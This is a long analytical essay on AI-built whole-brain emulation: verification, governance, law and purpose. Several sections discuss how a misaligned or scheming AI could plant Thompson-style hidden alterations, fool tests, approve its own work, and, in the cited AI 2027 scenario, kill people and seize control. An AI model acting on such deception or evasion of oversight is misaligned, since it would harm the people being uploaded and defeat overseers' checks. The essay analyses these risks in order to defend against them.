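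An AI that built emulations would probably write the software for tracing neurons and running the model, and perhaps the tools that testers use to inspect it. Thompson's compiler translated every program correctly except two that it was programmed to recognise. Tracing software could likewise work perfectly on mouse brains and alter only the results for human brains, which it could easily recognise by their size. This behaviour could be encoded in the billions of numbers in a trained neural network, which has no readable source code to inspect.

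The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later devised a defence against Thompson's attack. Programmers translate the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, use the result to translate the same source again, and compare the final product with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If they match, the suspect compiler contains nothing that its source code doesn't, unless both compilers share the corruption. A proof kernel is a good foundation because it is small enough for several teams to write their own versions by hand, which allows a similar comparison.

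### Having other AIs repeat the work

Separately built AIs could apply Wheeler's idea to an emulation. In the simplest version, a second AI would rebuild the emulation from the same images and published rules, using its own software. The results should match exactly, so any difference would reveal a fault or tampering in one of them. The comparison wouldn't test the rules, because both AIs would use the same ones.

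A second AI could instead redo the neuroscience from the beginning, without seeing the first AI's results. The two emulations would differ in detail, but testers could start them in the same state, give them the same experiences and see whether they diverged by more than the brain's own noise would explain. Repeating the experiments on cultured neurons alone might cost billions of dollars. Nobody could repeat the scan, so both AIs would work from the same images, and both emulations would lack anything those images missed.

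Agreement between emulations built by two AIs is stronger evidence that they are accurate if the AIs are more independent. Suppose each AI has a 10 percent chance of building a flawed emulation. If the flaws are unrelated, two flawed emulations will rarely agree, so comparing them will expose almost every problem. But if something the AIs share, such as the same misleading experiments, gives both emulations the same flaw 3 percent of the time, the comparison will miss it in those cases. AI developers use similar training methods and much of the same text, so a large part of the risk could be shared. Two misaligned AIs might also cooperate.

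### Letting AIs argue in front of a weaker judge

In 2018, OpenAI researchers proposed a method called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either of them. They hoped that a person who couldn't find a flaw in an argument could still recognise it once the rival AI pointed it out.

Early results were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two AI models that had read a story argued over the answer to a question about it, and judges who had not read the story then chose an answer. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without any help. But the answers were in the text, and the debaters could support their arguments with quotations that the judges knew were genuine. Debaters arguing over whether an emulation will still be the same person in ten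 years would have no such text to quote.

Larger gaps in ability make oversight harder. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker AI models could oversee stronger ones in several games, then estimated the success rate at a gap of 400 Elo points. In chess, a player with that advantage would be expected to score about 10 points for every one the weaker player scored. The estimated success rate was about 52 percent in debate, but only 10 percent when the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden in code. Finding a backdoor is much closer to finding a deliberate alteration in an emulation, and the gap between people and a superhuman AI could be much wider than 400 points.

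A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long that its opponent knows it contains an error but can't find it. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which an honest AI can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. Their proof assumes that small errors in the steps of an argument don't change its conclusion. That assumption may often fail for arguments about emulations, because the effects of a tiny bias in a plasticity rule can add up over years.

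Debate would be more useful if the critic had to demonstrate a defect. People could reward an AI critic for finding an experiment in which the emulation gave different results from living tissue or from a recording of the original brain. They could then run the experiment themselves, and a clear difference would show a defect whatever the AI's motives. If the critic found nothing, people still wouldn't know whether it had looked properly.

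### Sealing the scan and the tests

All of these checks need data that the builder can't change. As each image left the microscope, an independent organisation could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. It could also keep a full copy of the scan. After compression, the images would fill roughly 10 exabytes (10 million terabytes). Storing them in the cloud at $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $2.4 billion a year, and buying the hardware would be much cheaper. With the images intact, someone could later use better science to rebuild a badly made emulation, though the flawed emulation might not agree to be replaced.

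Fingerprints would not help if the microscope's software altered the images before they were fingerprinted. If the scanning method left the tissue intact, testers could image some blocks again with simpler instruments that people understood. Checking blocks at random would probably catch widespread tampering but miss a small, targeted change. If the AI had altered the images of 1 percent of the 1.2 million blocks, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered block. If it had altered the images of only 100 blocks, the chance would be 2.5 percent.

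Testers should also keep the tests secret from the AI. If it never saw the questions or the person's recorded answers, it couldn't fit the emulation to them. Ideally, the AI would have no access to the person's letters, messages or videos either, so that a match with those records would be evidence that the emulation is accurate. This would be hard for anyone with a large public record, and it would withhold data that the AI could legitimately use to fit the emulation. Each result reported to the AI would also reveal a little about the test, so testers would need to limit the number of attempts and use new questions each time.

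A superhuman AI could still predict much of what people would ask. Choosing questions at random from an enormous set would help against shortcuts. It would help less against an alteration that the AI designed to appear only in rare situations, because even a very large test covers a tiny fraction of the situations an emulation will encounter.

### What animal trials can and can't catch

Animal trials are probably the best protection against accidental errors, but they protect much less against deliberate alteration, because an AI could emulate every mouse accurately and alter only the human emulations. Mice also have no opinions about governments or AI companies, so animal trials cannot test whether emulation changes such opinions.

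Freezing the software before the human scan would close part of this gap. If the same version had to emulate the mice, the monkeys and the person, and no AI could intervene in between, the AI that wrote it could treat people differently only by hiding a rule for doing so in advance, as Thompson did. Emulating a human brain would still require some rules that animal brains don't need, and the AI could hide an alteration in those.

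### Whether an aligned AI makes checking unnecessary

These checks may still matter, despite the argument that an aligned AI will say truthfully whether the emulation is faithful and a misaligned AI far cleverer than people will defeat any test they devise.

This argument assumes that people know which kind of AI they have. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judges most current models to be pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. Checking an AI's work is one of the main ways to find out whether to trust it. An aligned AI can also be wrong about neuroscience. Its honesty would only ensure that it reported its doubts, and it would probably ask for animal trials itself.

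A misaligned AI that only wants to please its graders has no particular reason to corrupt an emulation. It will build a faithful one if that is the easiest way to pass their tests, so better tests would lead directly to better emulations. The other half of the argument leaves out this case because it assumes that every misaligned AI is a determined enemy.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the builder is honest, a 30 percent chance that it aims only to pass the tests, and a 10 percent chance that it is a schemer, with hidden aims and the ability to defeat any test. Suppose also that each kind of builder has a 50 percent chance of producing a faithful emulation, and that 95 percent of faithful emulations pass. If the builder has seen the tests, 5 percent of unfaithful emulations pass when the builder is honest, and 90 percent pass when it is either of the other two kinds. On average,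 39 percent of unfaithful emulations pass, so a pass justifies 71 percent confidence that an emulation is faithful. If hiding the tests from the builder lowers the pass rate to 5 percent for the kind that aims only to pass, but doesn't change the schemer's rate, the average falls to 13.5 percent and confidence rises to 88 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they show why checking can be worthwhile even when it can't stop the worst kind of AI. But after the tests are sealed, the schemer accounts for two thirds of the unfaithful emulations that still pass, although it had only a 10 percent chance of being the builder. More tests of the emulation would do little to reduce that share. People would need better evidence about the AI itself before they let it scan anyone.

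## Who would control the technology and permit its use

Testing the AI before it scans anyone helps only if somebody has the power to stop the AI. Uploading depends on four things that different people could control: the AI that supplies the method, the facility that scans brains, the computers that run the emulations, and the authority that permits the procedure.

### Four points of control

Control of uploading would involve four roles, each with different powers. Whoever runs the AI could refuse to upload someone or tell the AI to alter them. The operators of the scanning plant could scan a brain without consent or keep a copy of the images. The host, the organisation whose computers run the emulation, could pause it, copy it, edit its memories or read its thoughts for as long as it exists. The permitting authority, normally a government, could forbid uploading or order it for people who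 never asked for it.

| | Private laboratory | State | Many competing parties | The AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI that knows how | The laboratory, which need not release it | The government, through ownership or contract | Several firms and countries, perhaps months apart | The AI |
| Scanning plant | The laboratory or a contractor | A public hospital or a military site | Clinics in different countries | Robots that the AI directs |
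| Host computers | The laboratory's data centres, or rented ones | State data centres | Commercial hosts | Any computers the AI controls |
| Permission | The country where the plant stands | The same government | Each country separately | Nobody outside the AI |

A private laboratory could have everything it needs except legal permission. It could look for a country with lenient rules, but it would struggle to hide a plant with tens of thousands of microscopes. A state could have everything it needs, including permission, because it can own the equipment and write the law.

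An AI that had escaped human control wouldn't need permission to upload people. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story with two endings, includes a brief example. In the worse ending, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and its robots scan the victims' brains without their consent and store the copies "for future study or revival". By the end, the scans sit in a memory bank alongside those of other animals.

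### Who has the strongest AI today

Private laboratories currently hold the most capable AI. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some favour keeping the most capable AI internal and selling access through products in fields such as science and mathematics. A laboratory that did this with uploading could sell finished uploads without letting outsiders examine the AI that made them. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

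Keeping AI models for internal use is already common on a smaller scale. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily in August for coding and generating data, and had no plans to release it.

Competitors are only months behind the best public AI models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, 93 days behind the best proprietary one on 3 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in hacking and computer security higher, at six to seven months.

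Open-weight models must lag further behind the laboratories' internal models than behind their public ones. If a laboratory kept its best model private for six months, an open-weight model four months behind the public frontier would be ten months behind that private model. The shortest schedule for uploading described earlier was seven months, so on that schedule the leader could finish before anyone outside had an equally capable AI to check its work. If uploading takes several years, as seems more likely, other developers would have time to catch up. They would still need billions of dollars for a scanning plant, so a free AI model wouldn't make uploading available to everyone.

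Governments have some power over AI models. The US government has used it partly by making case-by-case decisions about access, and *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) reports that investors and executives wanted clear rules instead. If officials handled uploading the same way, they could decide who got to live on as an emulation without having to explain why.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. But its explanatory text suggests that an internal model still counts if a company needs it to provide a service to others, or if using it affects people's rights.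 A laboratory that sold uploads in Europe would therefore find it hard to argue that its AI was purely internal. The Commission could do much less about a laboratory that quietly uploaded a few of its own staff outside Europe.

### Scanning a living person

No court has ruled on uploading, so it would have to be judged under laws written for other purposes. In nearly every country, deliberately ending someone's life is homicide even if the person asked for it. Mind Matters' *AI and the Future of Murder* (2018) discusses whether killing someone while uploading their mind would be murder or only a modification. A prosecutor probably wouldn't need to settle that, because most American states define death as the irreversible end of either breathing and circulation or all brain function, and preserving a brain with chemicals ends both. The body would be dead even if the emulation were faithful,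 though evidence of that faithfulness might affect the sentence.

The closest precedent is a Californian case from 1992. Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour, wanted a cryonics organisation to freeze him before the tumour destroyed his brain, and asked the courts to protect the people who helped him. The appeal court refused because it found no constitutional right to another person's help in dying, and it said any change was up to the legislature.

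California has legalised assisted dying, but only for people expected to die within six months, who must take the drug themselves. In 2018 the founders of Nectome, a start-up that planned to preserve terminally ill people by pumping fixative through their blood vessels under anaesthesia, told MIT Technology Review that they believed California's law would allow it. Nobody has tested that belief in court, and the wording of the law makes it doubtful, because other people would have to pump in the fixative.

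Canada and the Netherlands let doctors give the fatal injection themselves, but Canada requires a serious and incurable condition, and the Netherlands requires unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. Neither law would cover a healthy person who wanted to become an emulation. Even for a patient who qualified, using fixative as the fatal drug would depart far from accepted practice. It would be much safer legally to let the patient die in the ordinary way and start preserving the brain minutes later. The delay would probably do little damage, since most practitioners think synapses remain traceable for at least a few hours if cooling begins quickly.

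Medical regulation would add another barrier. American law defines a medical device partly by its purpose, such as treating disease or changing how the body works. A company that advertised uploading as a treatment for terminal illness would probably need the Food and Drug Administration's approval for a trial, as well as the ethics committee's.

### Scanning a brain already in storage

The law permits far more once someone has died. American preservation organisations generally receive bodies and brains as anatomical gifts, under the same laws that let people leave their bodies to medical schools. Most cryonics organisations store their patients at very low temperatures. Sparks Brain Preservation in Oregon also uses chemical fixation, which is closer to what a scan needs. The main American rules on research ethics define a human subject as a living individual, so they wouldn't cover a scan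 of a donated brain, although a university might still require a review.

Other countries treat the freezing of dead bodies differently. France's highest administrative court ruled in 2006 that a family could not keep their dead parents frozen, because French law provides for burial or cremation. In 2016, England's High Court let the mother of a dying 14-year-old girl arrange for her daughter's body to be frozen after death, and the judge suggested that the practice needed proper regulation.

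Preservation also shows what can go wrong when one organisation has custody of people who can't object. In the 1970s a Californian cryonics group ran out of money and let nine bodies thaw. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI* considers whether arranging to be cryopreserved still makes sense given how uncertain AI makes the future. Anyone who signs up now is trusting an organisation to survive until scanning works, and then to choose a builder and a host that are still unknown.

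The law protects the resulting emulation even less than the brain. The EU's main data-protection law doesn't apply to the dead, though member states can make their own rules. No country treats an emulation as a person, so in law it would be software, and the host could delete or copy it unless a contract prohibited it. An emulation might also meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system, since it would be machine-based, work with some autonomy and turn inputs into decisions. The host would then have duties to regulators and customers, but few or none to the emulated person.

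*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that some digital minds might deserve moral or political status, but that human norms wouldn't always be appropriate for them. For example, if every emulation had a vote, someone rich enough could decide an election by running many copies.

### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

The better ending of *AI 2027* shows how a small group could end up with all four points of control without anyone planning it. After a whistleblower reveals that the leading company's AI may be misaligned, the White House expands its contract with the company and sets up an Oversight Committee of executives and officials. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The President then uses emergency powers to make the company's American rivals sell it most of their computers, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from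 20 to 50 percent.

By the end of 2027 the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The whole committee has to approve any change to the document that governs the AI's goals. Every member can read the records of everyone's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the others.

These rules protect the committee's members from one another but do much less for anyone outside it. The main text of this ending doesn't mention uploading, but the committee would already control the AI and most of the computers, and its members include the people who could approve the procedure. Robots could build the scanning plant. If the committee refused to upload a member of the public, that person couldn't have it done elsewhere.

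Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this arrangement could last. They expect that either the public will eventually demand control and the committee will give it up, or the committee will use the AI to end democracy. They consider both outcomes plausible, and stress that the story is a forecast rather than a recommendation.

### Rival states in *Plan A*

In 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments would find an estimated 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centres, which each side's auditors could inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train the AIs, under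 a capability limit that both countries would raise together. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor for suspicious behaviour, and everyone in the world could use the results.

Astral Codex Ten describes AIs curing diseases and probably conquering ageing, but doesn't discuss uploading. The agreement would still affect uploading. The plan pauses in the mid-2030s with AIs about as capable as the best human experts, and those AIs could begin the neuroscience. It also confines AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor, so a factory making scanning microscopes at this scale would probably have to be in one. An emulation would need about 20,000 of today's chips, so it would run in an inspected data centre, where a foreign government could help make sure nobody was secretly copying or mistreating uploaded people.

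The agreement wouldn't prevent every abuse. Of the 40 million H100-equivalents forecast for the end of 2026, the missing 1.5 percent would be 600,000, enough to run 30 hidden emulations. Inspection would also threaten privacy. To confirm that a computer isn't training a forbidden AI, inspectors need to know something about what it is doing. If it is running an emulation, looking too closely would amount to reading a person's mind. The agreement would need a way to prove that a program was an emulation without revealing what the emulated person was thinking.

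### How control of AI could become control of everyone

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies several ways a small group could use AI to take over a country. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AIs that obey only them. Someone could train AIs to be secretly loyal and have those AIs build equally loyal successors. A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves. *AI 2027* adds that rulers who seized power this way wouldn't need to keep their human supporters happy, because AIs could replace those supporters too.

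*How to make the future better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic once governments no longer need people's labour or military service. It suggests developing AGI through a multilateral project, or giving democracies outside the United States a bigger role in making chips, but concedes that such measures could make an arms race worse.

Uploading would add to these dangers because an uploaded dictator might never die, and many dictatorships have weakened or ended when the dictator died. A government that hosted its uploaded citizens could also threaten to pause them, or edit the ones who disagreed. Copying loyal officials would probably matter less, because at $40,000 an hour the copies would be a very expensive substitute for the loyal AIs the government would already have.

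### One controller or many

Central control has advantages. A single organisation could put everyone through the same audited process, and if it found a mistake in one upload, it would correct the others too. It could also limit the number of places where someone might secretly copy or torture an emulation. With many controllers, clinics competing to be first might skip the monkey trial, and customers would go to whichever country allowed them to skip it.

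Dispersing control among several hosts makes it harder to shut anyone out. If five hosts each have a 30 percent chance of refusing a particular person, and decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single host. The benefit disappears if they all refuse for the same reason, such as a law that binds them all.

Having many hosts makes it more likely that some emulations will be abused, but it also means that other hosts can help the victims. Suppose each host has a 2 percent chance of mistreating the emulations it runs. With 50 independent hosts of equal size, the chance that at least one is abusive is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. With a single host the chance is only 2 percent, but if it is abusive, every emulation is a victim. On average, 2 percent of emulations are mistreated in either case. If one of the 50 hosts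 is abusive, the other 49 can take in its victims and give evidence against it. If there is only one host, its victims have no other host to move to, and everyone who could testify from inside is in its power.

Competition might raise the 2 percent, because cheap hosts would save money on safeguards. A monopoly might also raise it, because it would attract people who want power. There isn't enough evidence to know which effect is larger.

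The best arrangement is probably different for scanning and hosting. Nobody can repeat a bad scan, so a strict common standard is worth some delay, and the cost of a scanning plant would keep the number of operators small anyway. A running emulation needs somewhere else to go if its host turns bad, which favours having many hosts and a legal right to move between them.

### Separating builder, host and auditor

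A more structured proposal would give the work to three organisations that don't control one another. The builder would turn the scan into an emulation, the host would run it, and the auditor would keep the sealed scan, test the emulation and be able to stop the process. Plan A already has a version of this for AI, in which companies train the models, licensed data centres run them, and a rival country's inspectors check both.

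An auditor would find it harder to check the host than the builder, because an emulation changes as it learns, so comparing it with the original file wouldn't show whether someone had edited it. The host could save the emulation's state every hour, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved state and record every input. The auditor would then pick an hour at random and rerun it from the saved state with the recorded inputs. If the software always gives the same result from the same state and inputs, the fingerprint of the rerun's final state should match the one the host published for the end of that hour. A mismatch would mean there had been a fault or an edit.

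Checking 1 percent of a year in this way would require repeating about 88 hours and cost $3.5 million. If the host had made edits in 300 different hours, the auditor would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, but it would miss a single edit 99 times out of 100. The auditor would also see everything the person had seen and heard in the hours it checked. If emulations are conscious, each check would make a copy of the person live through an hour and then end, which many people would find unacceptable.

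Having separate organisations build, audit and host an emulation makes secret alteration less likely but can make theft more likely. Suppose each organisation has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt. The builder could get away with an alteration only if the auditor was corrupt too, and the chance that both are corrupt is 1 percent. But if all three keep a complete copy of the emulation, the chance that at least one would misuse it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. The organisations could cut this to about 3 percent by encrypting the stored copies and splitting the key so that any two of them would have to cooperate to unlock a copy. The host would still need an unlocked copy to run the emulation.

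Storing a backup of an emulation for a month would cost about as much as running the emulation for two hours. Its state takes up three to five petabytes, which would cost $60,000 to $100,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices. Someone whose host went bankrupt could therefore wait in storage, as long as the other two organisations still existed and had agreed who would pay.

All of this depends on the three organisations being independent. Separating them would be pointless if one government owned them all or could give them all orders. An auditor from a rival country would help because it would have a strong reason to look for faults. However, it would also have a reason to invent them, and the mind of a foreign minister would be extremely valuable to its country's spies.

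The organisations would also need different AIs. If the auditor used the same superhuman AI as the builder, a misaligned AI could alter an emulation and then approve its own work. An auditor with an older or weaker AI would avoid that conflict but might miss the alteration. It would therefore be safest to begin uploading after at least two independent developers had AI capable of it, so the leading laboratory would have to wait for a competitor to catch up.

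## What uploading would be for once AI does everything better

Most early arguments for uploading assumed emulations would be useful, either as workers or as a safer alternative to AI. If superhuman AI comes first and is aligned, it will do nearly everything better than an emulation and at far lower cost. But people also want to upload for reasons that have little to do with usefulness, such as to avoid dying. An aligned AI might satisfy some of those wishes without uploading.

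### Work and AI safety

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* attributes the potential power of Hanson's emulated workers to their speed and their ability to be copied. AI already has both advantages, and an emulation costing $40,000 an hour could not compete with it.

Getting useful work out of an emulation might also involve treating it badly. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* imagines a company called OpenMind that builds an emulation, Emma, from scans of thousands of volunteers. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, Emma's thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis, and she needs roughly another million years to think clearly. The company then finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just had a nap and a nice holiday. For research, it plans to have her hand parts of a problem to copies of herself that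 exist only long enough to solve them. An employer with access to superhuman AI would have no reason to do any of this.

An aligned AI would also leave uploaded alignment researchers with nothing to solve, and if the AI weren't aligned, any uploads it had built would be a poor check on it. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes a related plan, which is to train an AI to imitate a particular person without scanning their brain, in the hope that it would act on that person's values. According to the post, the biggest obstacle is making sure the AI learns to predict only the person and not the world around them, which would require a very carefully constructed training environment.

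### Living longer

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, though mainly because fewer children died. Some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. At Davos, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he said the doubling might take only five to ten years. People who lived to 150 might then reach "escape velocity", where medicine adds years to their lives faster than the years pass, though Amodei admits that biology may not allow this.

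Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that if AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent of people would die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). He calls this estimate conservative. AI could also prevent many of the accidents, and the estimate excludes uploading with regular backups, which could extend life much further.

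A healthy person would therefore choose between uploading and medicine that leaves the brain intact. Doctors could stop most such treatments if they went wrong. If Amodei is right, the medicine would also be available before uploading.

Uploading would mainly add backups. Suppose an emulation has copies at three sites, each site has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in any year, and someone replaces lost copies at the end of each year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in one year is 0.01³, or one in a million, for a life expectancy of about a million years. But a corrupted software update or a court order might delete every copy at once. If the chance of that were 0.1 percent a year, life expectancy would fall to about 1,000 years, less than Bostrom's figure for people who had never uploaded. The advantage of backups therefore depends almost entirely on how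 rare such shared failures are.

Backups also can't protect anyone who still has a biological brain, because making the first copy destroys the brain. If such a person died in an accident that spared the brain, technicians could preserve it and upload the person afterwards. A healthy person who uploaded early would avoid the risk of an accident that left no brain to scan, but that risk would probably be small compared with the risks of the first uploads.

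The case is much stronger for people who have already died. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and future medicine can't help them unless someone preserves their brains. Several hundred people are in cryonic storage, and some brains are chemically fixed. To bring a fixed brain back to life, machines would have to undo chemical bonds throughout the tissue without disturbing anything else. Emulation avoids this because a scan needs fixed tissue anyway. Superhuman AI makes uploading more valuable for these people because it might make uploading possible.

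They would still need someone to pay. At the early price, running one emulation continuously would cost about $350 million a year. McKenzie and colleagues also worry that whoever controls the system running the person's mind might not have that person's interests at heart. They point out that this might matter more to someone who believes the emulation would be them, because they would be at the controller's mercy.

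Uploading wouldn't do much for people with dementia. Amodei expects AI to prevent Alzheimer's disease but thinks existing damage may be very hard to reverse. A scan would copy that damage, and neither treatment nor uploading could recover memories that had left no trace.

### Physical safety and space travel

Uploading has also attracted interest as a way to survive attacks. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the scenario's ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He points out that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly as they are, even though it also includes mind uploading and cures for ageing by 2029. Most of the defences he suggests are less exotic than uploading, such as cleaner indoor air, constant testing for infections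 and stronger immune systems. He estimates that together they could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of at least 10 to 20.

His more extreme suggestion is for people to replace their whole bodies with humanoid robots. Each person would continuously send backups to a second robot on Mars, made by a different company in case the first brand had a fault.

Early emulations would be far too big to run inside a robot. Twenty thousand H100 chips use about 14 megawatts, while a humanoid robot runs on a few hundred watts. The mind would have to stay in a data centre and control the robot by radio, so an attacker could destroy the data centre instead. Backing the mind up to Mars would be slow. In 2024 NASA sent data by laser at 25 megabits a second over roughly the average distance to Mars. At that speed, a four-petabyte emulation would take about 40 years to send. Flying the first copy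 there and transmitting only the changes would be quicker. Superhuman AI could improve all of this, and the brain's power use of 20 watts shows that physics doesn't rule out a portable mind. But all the AI chips forecast for the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations, so uploading couldn't protect a population of eight billion.

Replying in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) asks who would build the defences if every superintelligent AI were misaligned. abramdemski adds that the AIs could fail to produce any defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version. Tom Davidson is more hopeful, because human experts might notice that an AI had overlooked a good idea. Kokotajlo doubts that enough of the company's staff would see this as evidence of bad intentions.

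Uploading is an especially weak defence against a misaligned AI, because that AI might well be the system that built the emulation and controls the computers it runs on. With an aligned AI, vaccines and air filters could protect everyone much more cheaply. An upload would still be safer than a biological person from fire, drowning and disease, but would depend completely on electricity and computer security.

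Space travel suits emulations better. A paused emulation needs no food or air and hardly any power, and its four petabytes of data would fit on about 40 of today's largest solid-state drives. If a computer were already at the destination, a transmitter running at a gigabit a second could send the whole emulation in about a year, plus the signal's travel time. Running today's version during the journey, however, would take more than 50 times the power that the International Space Station's solar panels produce.

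Robot probes could explore other planets without people, so exploration doesn't require uploading. Uploading would help people who wanted to go themselves, and so would longer lives. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to reach the nearest star, a small part of a 1,400-year life.

### Keeping pace with AI

Andregg, Eon's chief executive, says brain emulation would let humans flourish in a world with superintelligence. He imagines an upload that "should feel like you" but is free from illness and death, can edit itself, and thinks fast enough to keep up with AI. As evidence that this is possible, he notes that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons.

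But by the earlier estimate an emulation could run at only about five times human speed, which is slower than Amodei expects powerful AI to be. Even at the AI's speed, a faithful copy of an average person would have an average person's memory and reasoning ability. Extra time helps with hard problems, but many people would not solve some of them however long they worked.

An upload could become smarter by changing its brain, but enough changes would make it a different person. *A world of competing human emulations*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a thought experiment in which an organisation that uses only human uploads competes with one that builds minds from scratch. The built minds don't resemble human brains, and they can hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven. The second organisation seems likely to win unless governments forbid such designs. An upload that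 tried to match those minds would also have to stop resembling a human brain.

Smaller changes would be less of a problem. Adults don't usually think they have died because they no longer want what they wanted at five. But as one participant in the discussion points out, people tend to approve of such changes afterward, using their new values. Small changes can also add up. If each upgrade preserved 98 percent of what a person cared about, only about 36 percent would be left after 50 upgrades, even if the person had been happy with every one.

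Unlike a biological person, an upload could guard against this by keeping a copy of its earlier self and asking that copy to judge the result. However, the earlier copy might not understand what the enhanced one had become, and it might object to being switched off afterwards.

If the AI is aligned, most people won't need to match its intelligence to be safe or prosperous. They may still want to understand what it is doing, and an AI teacher or improvements to the biological brain could help with that. Uploading would offer the most to people who wanted to have thoughts that no biological brain could have, and who didn't mind becoming someone else.

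### How uploads could outsource their minds away

Changing a mind to keep up with competitors could eventually leave nobody there. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a scenario in which uploads copy themselves and researchers learn to separate parts of their minds, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload might then rent a better arithmetic module. Later it might hire a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to make its personal decisions. Uploads who kept doing these things themselves would lose out to more efficient competitors.

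Bostrom describes a possible future society that is rich and technologically advanced but has no conscious beings left to enjoy it. He also describes a less extreme outcome, in which the workers are still conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks. Humour, love, games and friendship disappear because they don't help anyone compete.

Bostrom doesn't claim that either outcome is likely. The parts of a human mind may work well only with one another, so splitting them up might bring no advantage. Art and play might survive as ways of showing off ability, like a peacock's tail. He doubts this, because future minds could prove their abilities with less effort through an independent inspection. He concludes that if competition did push minds in this direction, the only way to avoid disaster in the long run would be a single decision-making authority with enough power to control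 how minds evolved.

This scenario changes if superhuman AI arrives before uploading. Companies could use AI for arithmetic, language and management from the start, so they wouldn't need to take uploaded people apart. Hardware would also limit the number of uploads at first. The world's 2026 supply of AI chips could run only about 2,000 uploads, a population that a single upload would reach in 11 weeks if the number of copies doubled every week.

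Running costs could still encourage uploads to give up parts of themselves. Most of the expense comes from storing synapses, so deleting a tenth of them might save around $35 million a year at the early price. An upload that let an AI handle its finances might decide to stop paying for the circuits it had used for arithmetic. Biological people can also rely on AI for almost everything, but they save no money by removing unused parts of their brains. Uploads would be under much less pressure to delete parts of themselves if someone else guaranteed their costs.

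### New kinds of experience

Some people might upload to experience things that a human brain can't. But Amodei expects AI-driven neuroscience to make everyday life much better without uploading. He thinks the moments of awe, inspiration or deep peace that many people have had could fill more of life. He also expects treatments for common problems such as anxiety or poor concentration. If he is right, these changes would satisfy much of the demand for better experiences.

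An emulation could go further because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Engineers might give it new senses, many more neurons, or a body with wings. Nobody knows how well it would adapt. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an upload needs a close copy of its original body to keep its identity and memories, or whether any body that provides suitable feedback would be enough. A pianist's skill, for example, depends partly on the length and strength of their fingers. An adaptable brain might learn to use new hands, but a frozen emulation could not, and one with slightly wrong plasticity rules might learn badly.

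All of this matters only if the emulation is conscious. If it isn't, the person has given up an ordinary life for no experience at all, though the emulation might still report that the wings feel wonderful.

### Purpose when nobody needs human effort

People who lived for centuries would also need something to do. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) is about what would give life meaning in a "post-instrumental" world, where AI can achieve every practical goal without human effort and people can reshape their own nature.

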